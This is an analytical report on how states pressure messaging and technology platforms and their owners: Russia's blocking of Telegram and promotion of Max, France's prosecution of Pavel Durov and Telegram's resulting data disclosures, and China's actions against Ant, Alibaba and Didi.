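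The state made Max hard to avoid. A December 2025 law requires the managers of apartment buildings outside Moscow to communicate with residents through it, and schools threatened pupils who refused to install it. Max is also on the "whitelist" of services that keep working when the authorities shut down mobile internet, as they now routinely do. In July 2026 the big mobile operators agreed not to charge for the data Max uses, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Mobile Carriers Waive Data Fees for State-Backed Max Messenger* (2026).

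Many Russians installed Max without trusting it. Mediazona reported that officials and managers of state companies were buying separate phones just for the app, and units fighting in Ukraine received instructions not to use it because it was not secure enough. In March 2026 a technical analysis on the Russian forum Habr found that the Android version checked whether a phone could reach Telegram and WhatsApp and whether a VPN was on, then reported back to Max's servers. Max's press service denied this and said the app needed the user's internet address for voice calls. That explanation was weak, because the calls use a standard technology that does not need such checks.

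### The pressure on VPNs

A VPN hides Telegram's traffic pattern from the filtering devices, so Roskomnadzor had to block VPNs too. By the end of February 2026 it said it had blocked 469 of them. The devices can recognize some common types by their traffic patterns. In other cases the system connects to a suspect server and blocks it if it behaves like a known VPN. Newer types are harder to detect because they imitate ordinary web browsing and give a permitted Russian site as their destination. Roskomnadzor could block everything that looks similar, but it would risk cutting off company networks and international banking connections.

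So the government turned to businesses that depend on its goodwill. Apple removed VPN apps from its Russian store almost every month, on the grounds that disobeying lawful orders could mean losing the store. Maksut Shadayev, the digital development minister, gave more than 20 large Russian internet companies, including the bank Sberbank and the online retailers Ozon and Wildberries, until 15 April to start refusing customers with a VPN switched on. Those that didn't risked losing their accreditation as IT firms, which brings tax breaks, and their place on the whitelist. He also told mobile operators to charge extra for more than 15 gigabytes of foreign traffic a month.

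The aim was presumably to make people choose between Telegram and their everyday shopping and banking. In practice the choice was less strict, because Android phones can exempt chosen apps from the VPN and some Russians carry two phones.

Nobody knows exactly how many people use VPNs. In a March 2026 poll by the independent pollster Levada, 36% of adults said they did, but others may not have wanted to admit it during an official campaign against VPNs. The American think tank CEPA cited a model based on search queries that estimated up to 66 million users in April, or more than 45% of the population.

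### How many users Telegram lost

The restrictions barely reduced Telegram's audience in the first months of 2026. *Russia blocks Telegram and cracks down on VPNs*, an analysis by the Polish state research centre OSW, cites Mediascope data showing over 94 million monthly users in the first quarter, about 1.5% fewer than in the previous quarter. The large fall came after April. In June, Mediascope counted 75.7 million monthly users for Telegram and 86.2 million for Max, according to *Kommersant*, Meduza's summary of an article in the business daily of that name.

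Daily use fell much further. The advertising group Rodnaya Rech found that Telegram's daily reach dropped by 49.3% between January and May, to 40.2 million people, according to www1.ru's *Russians spend less time online*. The January daily reach figures in the table below are calculated from the article's percentages.

| Measure | Who measured it | Earlier in 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
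| Telegram, monthly users | Mediascope | Over 94 million (first quarter) | 75.7 million (June) |
| Telegram, daily reach | Rodnaya Rech | About 79 million (January) | 40.2 million (May) |
| Max, daily reach | Rodnaya Rech | About 50 million (January) | 68.6 million (May) |
| Connection tests with signs of blocking | OONI | 72% (20 March) | 95% (10 April) |

Mediascope's monthly figure counts anyone who opened the app at least once that month, on a phone or a computer, according to Проскура's *Max обошел Telegram по охватам и стал самым популярным мессенджером в России* (2026). Someone who turns on a VPN once a week to read a news channel therefore counts fully towards the monthly total but towards the daily total on only one day in seven. Monthly use fell by about a fifth and daily use by about a half, most likely because many people kept Telegram but opened it less often. The comparison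 is rough because different companies measured the two. The analytics firm CloudBuying found a similar fall in daily reach over a year, from 55.3% to 28.7% of people aged 12 and over, according to *Две трети рекламодателей сохранят приоритет Telegram до конца года* (2026) in the government newspaper Российская газета.

VPNs explain how an app that failed 95% of connection tests could still have 75.7 million users. OONI tests whether the app connects without a VPN or similar tool, while the audience figures include people who got around the block. VPNs also make the audience harder to count, because a mobile operator sees only a connection to the VPN, and a user's internet address may suggest that someone in Moscow is in Amsterdam. Counts based on operator data or internet addresses will therefore miss some of Telegram's Russian users, so the audience may have fallen less than measured. Durov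 said in April that 65 million Russians were using Telegram through VPNs, but he had an obvious interest in a high number, and Re: Russia thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

www1.ru gave Max a daily audience of 87 million in June, more than Mediascope counted for the whole month. Both figures can be right only if they cover different populations. CNews' *Ежедневная аудитория Max превысила 90 миллионов пользователей* (2026) reports that Max's total of more than 140 million installations includes those in other former Soviet states. The same may be true of its daily audience, which passed 90 million in the autumn. Even on the lower figures, Max did better than analysts expected. OSW had written in April that it had failed to gain popularity.

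The block hurt the state's supporters more than its critics. *Novaya Gazeta*, an independent newspaper, calculated that pro-government channels on Telegram lost 40% of their views in the second half of March, against 17% for opposition channels. The opposition's readers already had VPNs, because Russia had for years been blocking the sites they read. Meduza interviewed the people behind five channels for *Russia has been blocking Telegram for months*, and most reported small losses. TV Rain, an opposition broadcaster, said its reach had fallen "not to a critical degree". The founder of the news channel Ateo Breaking said that entertainment channels had lost as much as 35% of their views. These are the channels' own accounts. Agentstvo, an investigative outlet, found that Russian channels lost roughly half their audience when Telegram was slowed again in late April and early May.

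It is less clear how long the effect will last. Re: Russia noted that earlier Russian blocks cut a service's audience sharply at first, but the audience then steadied or even grew again. Iran lost a similar fight over Telegram because so many people learned to use VPNs. But CEPA found that blocked platforms keep fewer users the longer a block lasts, and neither Iran nor Russia in 2018 had a domestic replacement as widely installed as Max.

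### What the block cost the state

On 3 April 2026, the apps and services of Sberbank, VTB and three other large banks failed. Turnstiles in the Moscow metro stopped accepting bank cards, and staff let passengers through free to prevent crowding. Fedor Muzalevsky, a technical director at the firm RTM Group, called the failure "friendly fire" from VPN blocking, and Durov also blamed the censorship. Natalya Kaspersky, a Kremlin supporter who co-founded the security company Kaspersky Lab, wrote that Roskomnadzor had brought down half the services on the Russian internet, but she retracted this the same day after speaking with the agency's head. Roskomnadzor reportedly told news outlets to delete stories linking the failure to its work. None of this proves that VPN blocking caused the failure, but it is a plausible explanation because disguised VPNs use the same kinds of encrypted connection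 as banks.

In a survey by the Russian Union of Industrialists and Entrepreneurs, 85% of companies described the effects of the internet restrictions, which included mobile shutdowns as well as the Telegram block, as "critical" or "significant". Soldiers had used Telegram to pass on battlefield coordinates and talk to their families, and military bloggers protested that the restrictions were undermining coordination at the front. The Irish Times' *‘Nothing works’* (2026) found dissent among pro-war reporters and regional governors, who rarely criticise the state.

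Over the same months, support for Putin's policies fell from 75.1% in January to 67.8% in early April, its lowest since February 2022, according to the state-run pollster VCIOM. The economy was also getting worse and mobile internet kept cutting out, so the Telegram block can account for only part of the fall. A few dozen people, mostly teenagers, gathered in Moscow on 29 March to protest against the blocking, and police detained 17 of them.

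The Kremlin kept the block but made some concessions. It postponed the fee on foreign traffic until after the parliamentary elections in September, and indefinitely delayed a register of mobile phones that would have made it harder to keep a second phone for VPNs. CEPA expected both measures to return.

### The charge against Durov

In February 2026, two pro-government newspapers, citing FSB materials, reported a criminal case over Durov's actions. He responded that the authorities were inventing pretexts to restrict Telegram, and called this "a sad spectacle of a state afraid of its own people".

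On 29 July the FSB announced that it had charged Durov with aiding terrorist activity and would put him on an international wanted list. РАПСИ's *Павлу Дурову предъявлено обвинение в содействии терроризму* (2026) carried the statement, in which the agency accused Telegram of leaving up channels, chats and bots that Ukrainian intelligence used to organise sabotage and fraud. Its main example was a dating bot. By the FSB's account, Ukrainian agents posed as young women and got Russian users to send a location for a date or pay for tickets through a fraudulent link. Other agents then posed as Russian officers, told the victims they had helped Ukraine target missiles or fund its army, and pressed them into arson or attacks on police. The FSB said it had detained 46 users of the bot in a year, aged 12 to 22.

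A platform could reasonably be expected to act on recruitment like this if the police reported it. The FSB's statement did not show which requests Telegram had received or how it had answered them. The timing also suggests another motive, since Russia had already been restricting the app for almost a year and was promoting a competitor. The Moscow Times gave the maximum sentence as 15 years, while Litvinova (2026) wrote in *Russia charges Telegram founder Pavel Durov with aiding terrorism* that Durov could face life in prison.

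Rosfinmonitoring, Russia's financial intelligence agency, put Durov on its list of extremists and terrorists the next day, according to CNews' *Основатель Telegram и «Вконтакте» официально объявлен экстремистом и террористом* (2026). Russian banks must freeze the money of anyone on that list. This probably had little effect on Durov, who lives in Dubai and holds French and Emirati citizenship, although a wanted notice could make some countries risky for him to visit. France had already arrested him in 2024 in a separate case. Telegram responded to the charge on X with a photo of Durov raising his middle finger.

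The charge may matter more to people still in Russia. In March, before the listing, a senior member of parliament suggested that Russia could designate Telegram itself as extremist or terrorist. Kolomychenko warned that this would put anyone who had paid for a subscription or advertisement on Telegram at legal risk. Listing the owner does not designate Telegram, but it gives advertisers and paying users a reason to worry.

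### Telegram in late 2026

Telegram still had a large audience in Russia, but its business there was shrinking. Ведомости's *Роскомнадзор впервые раскрыл объем рекламы в мессенджере Max* (2026) reports that, by Roskomnadzor's count, advertising budgets on Telegram fell by 22% in the first half of 2026. CloudBuying found that the number of labelled advertising posts had grown by 2%, so advertisers were probably paying less for each. The authorities were allowing advertising on Telegram until the end of 2026 and had not decided what would happen after that.

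People were still posting on Telegram in large numbers. In September, Max and Telegram together carried 692 million of the 1.42 billion posts on Russian social media, according to *Max и Telegram стали крупнейшими источниками публикаций в соцмедиа* (Сергеева, 2026). On 26 October users complained of another widespread failure. Two weeks later the state news site Vesti was still inviting readers to follow its Telegram channel, beside an article on Telegram's moderation. *С начала ноября Telegram заблокировал свыше 707 тысяч групп и каналов* (Лаврентьева, 2026) reported that the company had removed more than 707,000 groups and channels since the start of November, 2,963 of them connected with terrorism. These figures come from Telegram and don't show whether it removed what Russia had asked it to.

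Russia has moved millions of people to Max, a messenger it can supervise, for at least part of their communication. Durov has not publicly accepted its terms. In the spring he promised to keep making Telegram's traffic harder to detect, and he had little reason to expect that giving in would end the dispute. Brazil named its conditions and let X back once the company had met them, but Russian officials treated Telegram as hostile only a year after calling it the "main way to get information", and they now had Max to protect. Telegram also claimed more than a billion monthly users worldwide in 2025, so losing Russia entirely would have reduced Durov's audience by less than a tenth.

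## Telegram in France after the arrest of its owner

French police arrested Pavel Durov, Telegram's owner, on 24 August 2024 at Le Bourget airport, near Paris. Sixteen countries have restricted access to Telegram at some point, according to Kommersant, but French prosecutors left the service running and pursued Durov. Thirty days after the arrest, Telegram widened the range of cases in which it would give users' data to the police. It answered four French requests for user data in the first quarter of 2024 and 673 in the fourth.

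### The arrest and the twelve suspected offences

Paris prosecutors opened an inquiry in February 2024 because of what their head, Laure Beccuau, called a "near total absence of a response" from Telegram to requests from the French authorities (Fortune, 2024). The company had also refused to help with a child abuse investigation, according to *Here's What Telegram Giving Data to the U.S. Government Looks Like* (Cox, 2026). On 8 July the case went to investigating judges, who in France investigate serious or complex crimes and decide whether anyone should stand trial. Their investigation named no suspect at first, according to *Décryptage des récentes poursuites à l'encontre du fondateur de la messagerie TELEGRAM* (Dufourq, 2024), so Durov may not have known what he was risking when he flew to France.

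Telegram's conduct in France falls somewhere between delay and open defiance. In 2014 Durov had published Russian orders to VKontakte and publicly refused them, whereas Telegram mostly did not reply to the French authorities. But it had announced in its privacy policy that it would disclose data only on terrorism suspects, so French police investigating other crimes could tell in advance that they were unlikely to get anything.

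Two days after the arrest, Beccuau listed twelve suspected offences:

- complicity in running an online platform to enable illegal transactions, as part of an organised group
- refusing to give the authorities information they needed for lawful interceptions
- complicity in five kinds of crime by users: possessing child sexual abuse images, distributing them, drug trafficking, organised fraud and supplying hacking tools
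- criminal conspiracy
- money laundering
- three counts of supplying or importing encryption tools without the declaration that French law requires

The encryption counts against Durov carry much shorter sentences than he has suggested. He has spoken of a dozen accusations, each carrying up to ten years in prison.

On 28 August the judges placed Durov under formal investigation, which English-language news reports often call being charged. This step comes before any decision on a trial and requires serious or consistent evidence that the person took part in an offence. The judges released him on condition that he post five million euros in bail, report to the police twice a week and stay in France. The bail is unlikely to have troubled a billionaire, but the exit ban probably did, since it kept him away from Dubai.

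### How the main offence reaches a person

The platform offence dates from a law of January 2023, which made it a crime for a person who runs an online platform to knowingly let others trade manifestly illegal goods, content or services. Beccuau chose the organised-group version, which raises the maximum penalty from five years in prison to ten years and a fine of €500,000.

French law lets prosecutors pursue both a company and the people who acted for it over the same facts. A court can fine a company or restrict its business, but it can imprison only people. Telegram presumably had few assets in France for a court to seize, but Durov was a French citizen who visited the country.

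To convict Durov, prosecutors would have to prove what he personally knew and did. The unanswered requests may help them prove what he knew, since Telegram learns of a particular drug seller when it receives a request about that seller. If Durov decided that Telegram should ignore such requests, he would struggle to claim that he knew nothing of the crimes.

The second part looks harder because French courts have usually required an accomplice to do something to help, and failing to prevent a crime is generally not enough. Durov's lawyers could argue that leaving a channel online is only a failure to act. Prosecutors could answer that Telegram built and ran the tools the sellers used, including a search feature that helped buyers find the sellers.

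Because Durov controls Telegram, he has few other people to blame. If ignoring the police was a decision, he either made it or could have reversed it. By contrast, the administrator of X's Brazilian subsidiary could plausibly say that she had no power over the platform, and the chief executive of a widely held company might blame the board or the legal department.

### What Telegram disclosed before and after

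Until September 2024, Telegram's privacy policy allowed disclosure only when a court order identified someone as a terrorism suspect, and then only of that person's phone number and IP address. The policy added: "So far, this has never happened." On 23 September Durov announced a new rule, which he said would deter criminals from abusing the service (Fortune, 2024). Telegram may now disclose the same data on a suspect in any criminal case that involves a breach of its terms of service, if it receives a valid judicial order and its own legal analysis supports disclosure.

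The number of answered requests then rose sharply. In the United States, Telegram answered 14 requests for data on 108 users between January and September 2024, according to 404 Media's *Telegram Confirms it Gave U.S. User Data to the Cops* (2024). 404 Media's *Telegram Hands U.S. Authorities Data on Thousands of Users* (2025) put the full-year total at 900 requests covering 2,253 users, so Telegram answered nearly all of them in the last three months. The French figures for 2024 in The New Arab's *Surge in Telegram user data passed to French authorities* add up to 893 requests covering 2,072 users. Worldwide, Telegram disclosed data on 5,826 users in the first quarter of 2024 and 22,777 in the first quarter of 2025, according to 404 Media's *Telegram Gave Authorities Data on More than 20,000 Users*.

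| Requests Telegram answered | Jan–Mar 2024 | Apr–Jun 2024 | Jul–Sep 2024 | Oct–Dec 2024 | Jan–Mar 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 4 | 6 | 210 | 673 | 668 |
| United States | 14 over these nine months | | | 886 | 576 |
| India | 2,461 | 2,151 | 2,380 | about 7,650 | over 9,000 |
| Brazil | 75 | 63 | 65 | not available | not available |

The Indian and American figures for the last quarter of 2024 are the annual totals minus the first nine months. *Telegram Transparency Report Highlights Rising Data Demands from Law Enforcement* (Bîzgă, 2025) gives the annual total for India, and WizCase's *Telegram Shared Data On 22,000+ Users* gives the French figure for early 2025.

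Figures for later periods are scarce. In October 2026, Cox still gave the 2024 total for the United States. He also described a letter that shows what the police receive. A US court had ordered Telegram to disclose data on a man in Louisiana whom prosecutors accuse of taking part in the October 2023 attack on Israel. In the letter, dated 4 September 2026, Telegram gave his user number, phone number, name and the IP address of his last login. The letter contained no messages, although Telegram can read ordinary chats, which are not end-to-end encrypted. Telegram wrote that it was replying "voluntarily" and did not accept American jurisdiction. According to *What Telegram hands US investigators, per a court letter* (2026), an article by the website VPNLab.io, the company added that its reply might be incomplete.

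Telegram cooperates on terms it sets. In most investigations, though, the police need a phone number and an internet address to find a person, and Cox judged that the company now routinely discloses such data.

Moderation is harder to assess. Ancell (2026), in *Durov deems GTA 6 less realistic as crime gangs don’t use Telegram*, reported that Telegram blocked 43.5 million groups and channels in 2025, or about 119,000 a day. The figure doesn't show how many were criminal or how long they had been online.

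### Whether the arrest caused the change

All these figures come from Telegram. Its transparency bot, an automated account inside the app, shows users the totals for their own region only. Two researchers, one of them Etienne Maynier of Human Rights Watch, therefore collect reports from volunteers in different countries and publish them online, according to SecurityWeek. Many countries are missing, so the worldwide total is probably too low. If volunteers covered more countries in 2025 than in 2024, that would explain some of the growth. The national figures don't have this problem, but outsiders can't check them either. The Record could not verify the Indian and Brazilian figures for its article *Telegram has disclosed criminal data to authorities for years, Durov says*.

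The bot also counts only the requests that Telegram fulfilled. Without the number it received, nobody can work out how many it refused, or whether the increase came from Telegram complying more often or from police sending more requests. Both probably contributed, since police had little reason to write to Telegram when it never replied and more reason after its owner announced that it would.

A week after announcing the new policy, Durov wrote that "little has changed" and that Telegram had been disclosing criminals' data for years. He cited nearly 7,000 answered requests from India and about 200 from Brazil since January. He said European requests had risen because more authorities had started using the correct channel. He and his supporters say Telegram did not answer most earlier French and European requests because they went to the wrong department.

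The Indian and Brazilian figures show that Telegram did not ignore every government before the arrest. They also seem to conflict with its privacy policy, which claimed that no disclosure had ever happened, although Durov said that the September change "unified" the policy across countries, so Indian users may have had a different one. If Telegram was answering about 25 Indian requests a day in early 2024, it clearly had the staff and procedures to answer French ones. India is its largest market, and in Brazil the threat of a national block had already made the company comply in 2022. Telegram therefore seems to have cooperated where losing access would have hurt it.

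A wrong address could explain some of the French increase, though the arrest probably did much to bring the right address to French investigators' attention. But a wrong address can't explain the increase in India, where the police had been getting answers all along. *Telegram's surge in data-request compliance* (Shelton, 2025) reports that Telegram answered about three times as many Indian requests in the last quarter of 2024 as in the quarter before, and that India accounted for nearly 10,000 of the 22,777 users in early 2025.

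The increase was much larger in countries whose requests Telegram had mostly left unanswered. French disclosures rose more than a hundredfold between the second quarter of 2024 and the fourth, and American ones rose by even more, from an average of about five a quarter. The United States had not arrested Durov, so he seems to have changed Telegram's general practice rather than just its treatment of France. The French and American figures then levelled off or fell in early 2025, possibly because police had sent a backlog of old requests as soon as the company began to reply.

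The French figure of 210 for July to September is harder to interpret, because the arrest on 24 August fell in the middle of that quarter. If most of those answers came after the arrest, Telegram changed its practice weeks before it changed its written policy.

The arrest is the most likely cause of Telegram's increased disclosures, both because it put pressure on Durov and because the publicity encouraged police elsewhere to renew their requests. Debt may also have given Telegram a reason to cooperate. Durov told investigators that the company owed $2 billion, according to the South African broadcaster eNCA, and lenders may have wanted it to look more respectable. But debt on that scale takes years to build up, so it is a weaker explanation for disclosures that multiplied within weeks.

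It is less clear which part of the pressure mattered most, because the threat of prison, the exit ban and the prospect of repeated questioning all began within days. The letter to the American investigators came about ten months after the exit ban ended, so Telegram did not return to its old practices as soon as Durov could travel. But he was still under formal investigation and might behave differently if the judges dropped the case.

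### Objections to prosecuting the owner

Telegram first responded that it was absurd to hold a platform or its owner responsible for abuse of that platform, according to Bloomberg's *Telegram says CEO Durov has nothing to hide after arrest in France* (2024). Durov argued that a country unhappy with an internet service should take legal action against the service. He called it a "misguided approach" to charge a chief executive with other people's crimes under laws from before the smartphone, according to Fortune's *Telegram CEO Pavel Durov hits ‘misguided approach’* (2024). His objection to old laws does not apply to the main offence, which was created only 19 months before his arrest.

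Durov's broader complaint is more serious. The head of any large platform knows that some users commit crimes on it, so if general knowledge were enough, prosecutors could charge almost any platform head. The platform offence is easier to justify if "knowingly" means that the person knew about particular sellers or channels and chose to leave them alone. No court has yet decided which reading applies to Durov.

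The prosecutors' answer rests mainly on Telegram's failure to respond to authorities. One of the twelve suspected offences is refusing to hand over information, which concerns the company's own conduct rather than its users'. Other governments had similar complaints. Authorities around the world had sent Telegram subpoenas and court orders over the years, according to a Wall Street Journal account cited by Fortune (2024). Beccuau could have brought a case on the refusal alone. That would have avoided much of the criticism, but it would also have exposed Durov to a much lighter sentence and put less pressure on him.

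Edward Snowden, who exposed mass surveillance by American intelligence in 2013, called the arrest "an assault on the basic human rights of speech and association." President Emmanuel Macron replied that it was "in no way a political decision" and that the judges would decide, according to Fortune (2024). Durov disputes that French prosecutors are independent, and he has a point, since they work under the authority of the justice minister. But the investigating judges, who control the case and set his bail terms, do not work under the minister. In 2025 Durov claimed that the head of France's foreign intelligence service had asked him to silence conservative channels before an election in Romania, which the service denied. If true, the claim would be a good example of how a state could exploit a pending criminal case to get favours no court had ordered.

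Some critics worry most about governments without independent judges. France obtained a worldwide change in Telegram's policy before any court had decided whether Durov had committed a crime. Such a government could get a dissident's phone number the same way, by arresting an owner at an airport and letting the case drag on. *Russia charges Telegram founder Durov with aiding terrorism* (Connor, 2026) reports that the July 2026 charge also concerned what users did on Telegram. Russia had little need of the French example, but French officials may now find it harder to condemn a foreign government for prosecuting a platform's owner.

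Telegram's new rule also puts users elsewhere at risk, because it covers judicial orders from any country and many governments treat criticism as a crime. The terms of service and the company's legal analysis are supposed to filter out abusive requests, but Telegram does not publish its refusals, so outsiders cannot tell how well this works. The criminals who were the rule's stated target were slow to leave. Some hacker groups said they would move to rival services, but the security company Kela saw no mass exodus in the first weeks.

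Arresting owners may also lead others to stay out of the country. France could arrest Durov only because he chose to fly to Paris. In July 2025, Beccuau's office took a similar approach to X, opening an inquiry that covered both the company and individuals (Beccuau 2025). When French investigators summoned Musk in that case, he did not come.

### The case since 2025

Durov's tone became more cooperative while the judges kept him in France. He told them that Telegram had provided data on more than 10,000 users in the first half of 2024 and promised to improve its moderation. His lawyers continued to fight the case. By the end of July 2025, when the judges questioned him for a third time, for more than nine hours, the defence had filed several motions. It had also requested a constitutional review of the proceedings and a ruling from the European Union's highest court, according to Sultanli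 (2025), in *Pavel Durov’s trial raises questions about Telegram’s future*.

The judges relaxed his bail terms gradually. In July 2025 they let him travel to Dubai for up to two weeks at a time, and in November they lifted the travel ban, which had lasted more than 14 months. A year after his arrest, he had written that the investigation was "still struggling to find anything that I or Telegram did wrong", as The Sun Malaysia's *Telegram founder Durov criticises French investigation one year after arrest* reported.

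Even after he was free to leave, Durov returned to Paris for a fourth round of questioning in July 2026. It lasted more than six hours, according to Российская газета. His lawyers said afterwards that the investigators still had no evidence for the accusations. The lawyers also said they planned to challenge the French proceedings in France and before European bodies. Durov may have come back to protect his French citizenship and his freedom to travel in Europe, since the judges could have issued an arrest warrant if he had stayed away.

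By early December 2026, more than two years after the arrest, there were no reports of a trial date or a dismissal. French law sets no fixed deadline for an investigation like this and requires only that it end within a "reasonable time". Durov remains under formal investigation, and the judges can still send him to trial or drop the case.

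## China's measures against Ant, Alibaba and Didi

Chinese regulators seldom had to wait for an owner to enter the country, as France did with Durov, because China's technology companies had most of their licences, staff, customers and founders there. From late 2020, regulators stopped the payments company Ant's share sale, which would have been the world's largest, fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan and the ride-hailing company Didi 8.03 billion, and pressed Jack Ma to give up control of Ant.

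Ma criticised financial regulation in a speech, and Didi went ahead with a foreign listing that officials had reportedly urged it to delay, but neither publicly refused a formal order. Their cases therefore show how much a home state can do to a controlling owner, but give little evidence of how long a determined owner could resist.

### Ma's speech and the halted share sale

Ma co-founded the e-commerce company Alibaba in 1999, and Ant grew out of its payment service, Alipay. By 2020 Ant also sold investments and insurance and arranged loans for hundreds of millions of people. China's securities regulator approved its Shanghai listing on 21 October 2020. Three days later, at a finance conference there, Ma accused Chinese banks of a "pawnshop mentality" because they lent against collateral. He also dismissed the Basel accords, the international rules on bank capital, as an old people's club.

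On 2 November the central bank and three other financial regulators summoned Ma and Ant's two top executives. The next day, two days before trading was due to begin, the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing, and Ant stopped the Hong Kong half of the sale. The sale would have raised $34 billion, according to Ren's Bloomberg opinion column *Xi Is Right to Close the Pandora's Box Manus Opened* (2026).

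The exchange cited the summons and a change in the rules for financial technology. Regulators had published draft rules on online lending on the day of the summons. Partner banks, or investors who bought the loans as securities, carried about 98% of the credit Ant arranged, according to its prospectus. Under the draft, an online lender would have to fund at least 30% of any loan it made jointly with a bank. On a joint loan of 100 yuan, Ant would have to put up at least 30 yuan of its own money instead of about 2. It would therefore need far more capital, and investors would see it much less as a technology company.

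A regulator could reasonably worry about a lender that earns fees on loans and bears almost none of the losses. But the same concern applied on 21 October, when the securities regulator let the sale proceed. The Wall Street Journal reported that President Xi Jinping personally decided to stop the sale after Ma's speech. The speech probably determined the timing, and the concern about lending gave regulators a sound reason to act. Ant did not contest the decision. It apologised to investors and promised to embrace regulation.

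Ma then did not appear in public until 20 January 2021, when he spoke to rural teachers by video. *Chinese billionaire Jack Ma cedes control of fintech giant Ant Group* (Chen, 2023) reported that he had mostly stayed out of public view since the speech. The authorities never announced a charge or a travel restriction against him, and he later spent long periods abroad, including in Japan. He may have judged it safer to keep quiet, or someone may have told him to.

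### Alibaba's fine

The State Administration for Market Regulation, China's competition authority, opened an investigation into Alibaba on 24 December 2020. On 10 April 2021, it announced a fine of 18.228 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) because Alibaba had, since 2015, punished merchants who also sold on rival sites, a practice known in China as "choose one of two". The fine was 4% of the company's 2019 sales in China of 455.7 billion yuan, and the law allowed up to 10%.

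The case took less than four months. Alibaba accepted the penalty at once, and its Hong Kong shares rose by more than 6% on the next trading day, presumably because investors had feared a harsher penalty. The company had to report on its compliance for three years, and in August 2024 the authority announced that Alibaba had stopped the practice.

Ma did not control Alibaba through his shares. He held only about 5% and had retired as chairman in 2019. A group of senior managers, the Alibaba Partnership, had the right to nominate most of the directors, which the Hong Kong exchange treats as a form of unequal voting. The merchants' complaint predated Ma's speech and had little to do with it. The competition case may have been overdue, but the authority opened it two months after the speech, and many investors saw it as part of the state's response to the speech.

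### How Ma lost his votes and kept his shares

Ant's case is more useful for studying how to remove an owner's control, because Ma controlled the company with a small stake. He owned about 10% of Ant but held 53.46% of the votes, according to Finextra's *Jack Ma cedes control of Ant Group*.

The difference came from two investment partnerships, Hangzhou Junhan and Hangzhou Junao, which held 31.04% and 22.42% of Ant, or 53.46% together. In a limited partnership, most partners supply money and share the profits, while a general partner decides how to vote the partnership's shares. One company, Hangzhou Yunbo, was the general partner of both. Ma owned only 34% of Yunbo, as ZDNET's *Jack Ma to cede control of Alibaba's fintech business in shareholder revamp* reported. But an agreement with Yunbo's other owners gave him control of its decisions on how the partnerships used their rights in Ant,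 and so of a majority of Ant's votes.

Alibaba Group's stock exchange filing *Ant Group Announced Changes to Major Shareholders' Voting Structure* describes two changes that Ant announced on 7 January 2023. Ma and Yunbo's other owners would end their agreement, and Junhan would get a new general partner. Each of the two general partners would have five equal owners, ten people in all, including Ma.

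| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Who votes Junhan's 31.04% | Yunbo, on Ma's decision | A new company that Ma and four others own equally |
| Who votes Junao's 22.42% | Yunbo, on Ma's decision | Yunbo, which five other people own equally |
| Votes attributed to Ma | 53.46% | 6.208% |
| Ma's economic stake | About 10% | Unchanged |

Global Times' *Ant Group optimizes corporate structure as Jack Ma's voting share drops* calculates the new figure as 20% of 31.04%. Ma can't cast this share as he likes, because the five owners of the new general partner decide together how to vote the whole 31.04%. If they decide by majority, Ma needs two of the other four, and the partnership would still hold well under half of Ant's votes. Finextra described the change as a cut in Ma's stake to 6%, but only his voting share fell. According to the filing, no shareholder's economic interest changed.

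No regulator published an order requiring the change, which Ant presented as an improvement in its governance. China Banking News attributed it to regulators' efforts to force Ma out of control. Regulators had strong leverage over Ant because it needed their approval to become a financial holding company, a status with capital requirements similar to a bank's. In December 2023 the central bank recognised that Alipay no longer had a controller, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese fintech giant Ant Group gets approval for no-controller status*.

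Removing votes this way is attractive to a state because nobody has to buy out the owner, as Usmanov's company had to at VKontakte. The same managers kept running the business, and Ma had less reason to fight because he kept his share of the profits. But the process took more than two years from the first summons and relied on Ma's signature. If an owner refused to sign, the state would need a law or a court order to end the agreement.

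Ma also gave up the chance to list Ant soon, because mainland and Hong Kong rules make a company wait to list after a change of controller. It is unclear how independent the other nine people are. They include Ant managers who had worked under Ma for years, and they could still choose to follow his advice.

In July 2023 the central bank and other agencies fined Ant and its subsidiaries 7.123 billion yuan for breaking rules on matters ranging from consumer protection to money-laundering controls. The agencies said they had corrected most of the outstanding problems at the big platforms' financial businesses.

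### Didi's listing in New York

Didi was China's dominant ride-hailing company, and its data included where its passengers lived, worked and travelled. It listed in New York on 30 June 2021 and raised about $4.4 billion. The Wall Street Journal reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had suggested weeks earlier that Didi delay the listing and examine its network security. Didi apparently took this as advice rather than an order. No Chinese rule then required a security review before a foreign listing, and Didi's investors were keen to sell.

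The regulator opened a cybersecurity review on 2 July and barred Didi from registering new users until it ended. On 4 July it ordered app stores to remove the app, and a few days later it extended the removal to 25 related apps. Existing users could still order rides, so the public avoided most of the inconvenience Brazilians faced when they lost X. But Didi could not compete with its rivals for new customers and drivers.

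The review lasted just over a year. Didi announced in December 2021 that it would leave the New York exchange. It told shareholders that it could not complete the review and bring its apps back without delisting, and they approved the move in May 2022. When the shares stopped trading there that June, they were down more than 80% from their offer price.

On 21 July 2022 the regulator fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion. It found sixteen kinds of violation going back to June 2015, including collecting passengers' facial recognition data and screenshots from their phones. The fine was about 4.6% of the company's 2021 revenue, close to the 5% ceiling in the Personal Information Protection Law. That law took effect in November 2021, four months after the listing, but the regulator reasoned that the violations had continued after it took effect.

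It also fined the chairman and chief executive, Cheng Wei, and the president, Jean Liu, 1 million yuan each, the most the law allowed for an individual but a trivial sum for either of them. The fines mattered because they named both as personally responsible, and the same law allows regulators to bar such people from senior posts for a time. The regulator did not bar them, and both kept their jobs.

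The regulator accused Didi of refusing explicit requirements and pretending to comply, which complicates the claim that Didi never defied anyone. It did not publish the requirements or say when it had issued them. If the accusation is fair, Didi evaded the requirements quietly and never refused them in public. Didi accepted the penalty and thanked the authorities. It could register new users again from January 2023, eighteen months after the ban.

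The state got everything it is known to have wanted from Didi, but shareholders who had no say in when the company listed lost heavily. The Japanese investor SoftBank and the American company Uber both held large stakes. China also closed the gap in its rules by requiring, from February 2022, any platform with the personal data of more than a million users to undergo a cybersecurity review before listing abroad.

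### Golden shares

A golden share is a small stake with special rights, such as a board seat or a veto over certain decisions. It gives a state influence inside a company before any offence, whereas fines and reviews come afterwards. Britain used golden shares in the 1980s to keep a say in industries it had privatised. In China they are called "special management shares", and the stake is usually 1%.

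In April 2021 a state-backed company took 1% of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. A fund linked to the internet regulator holds a similar stake in the main operating company of Weibo, a social network. In January 2023 another such fund took 1% of an Alibaba digital media subsidiary.

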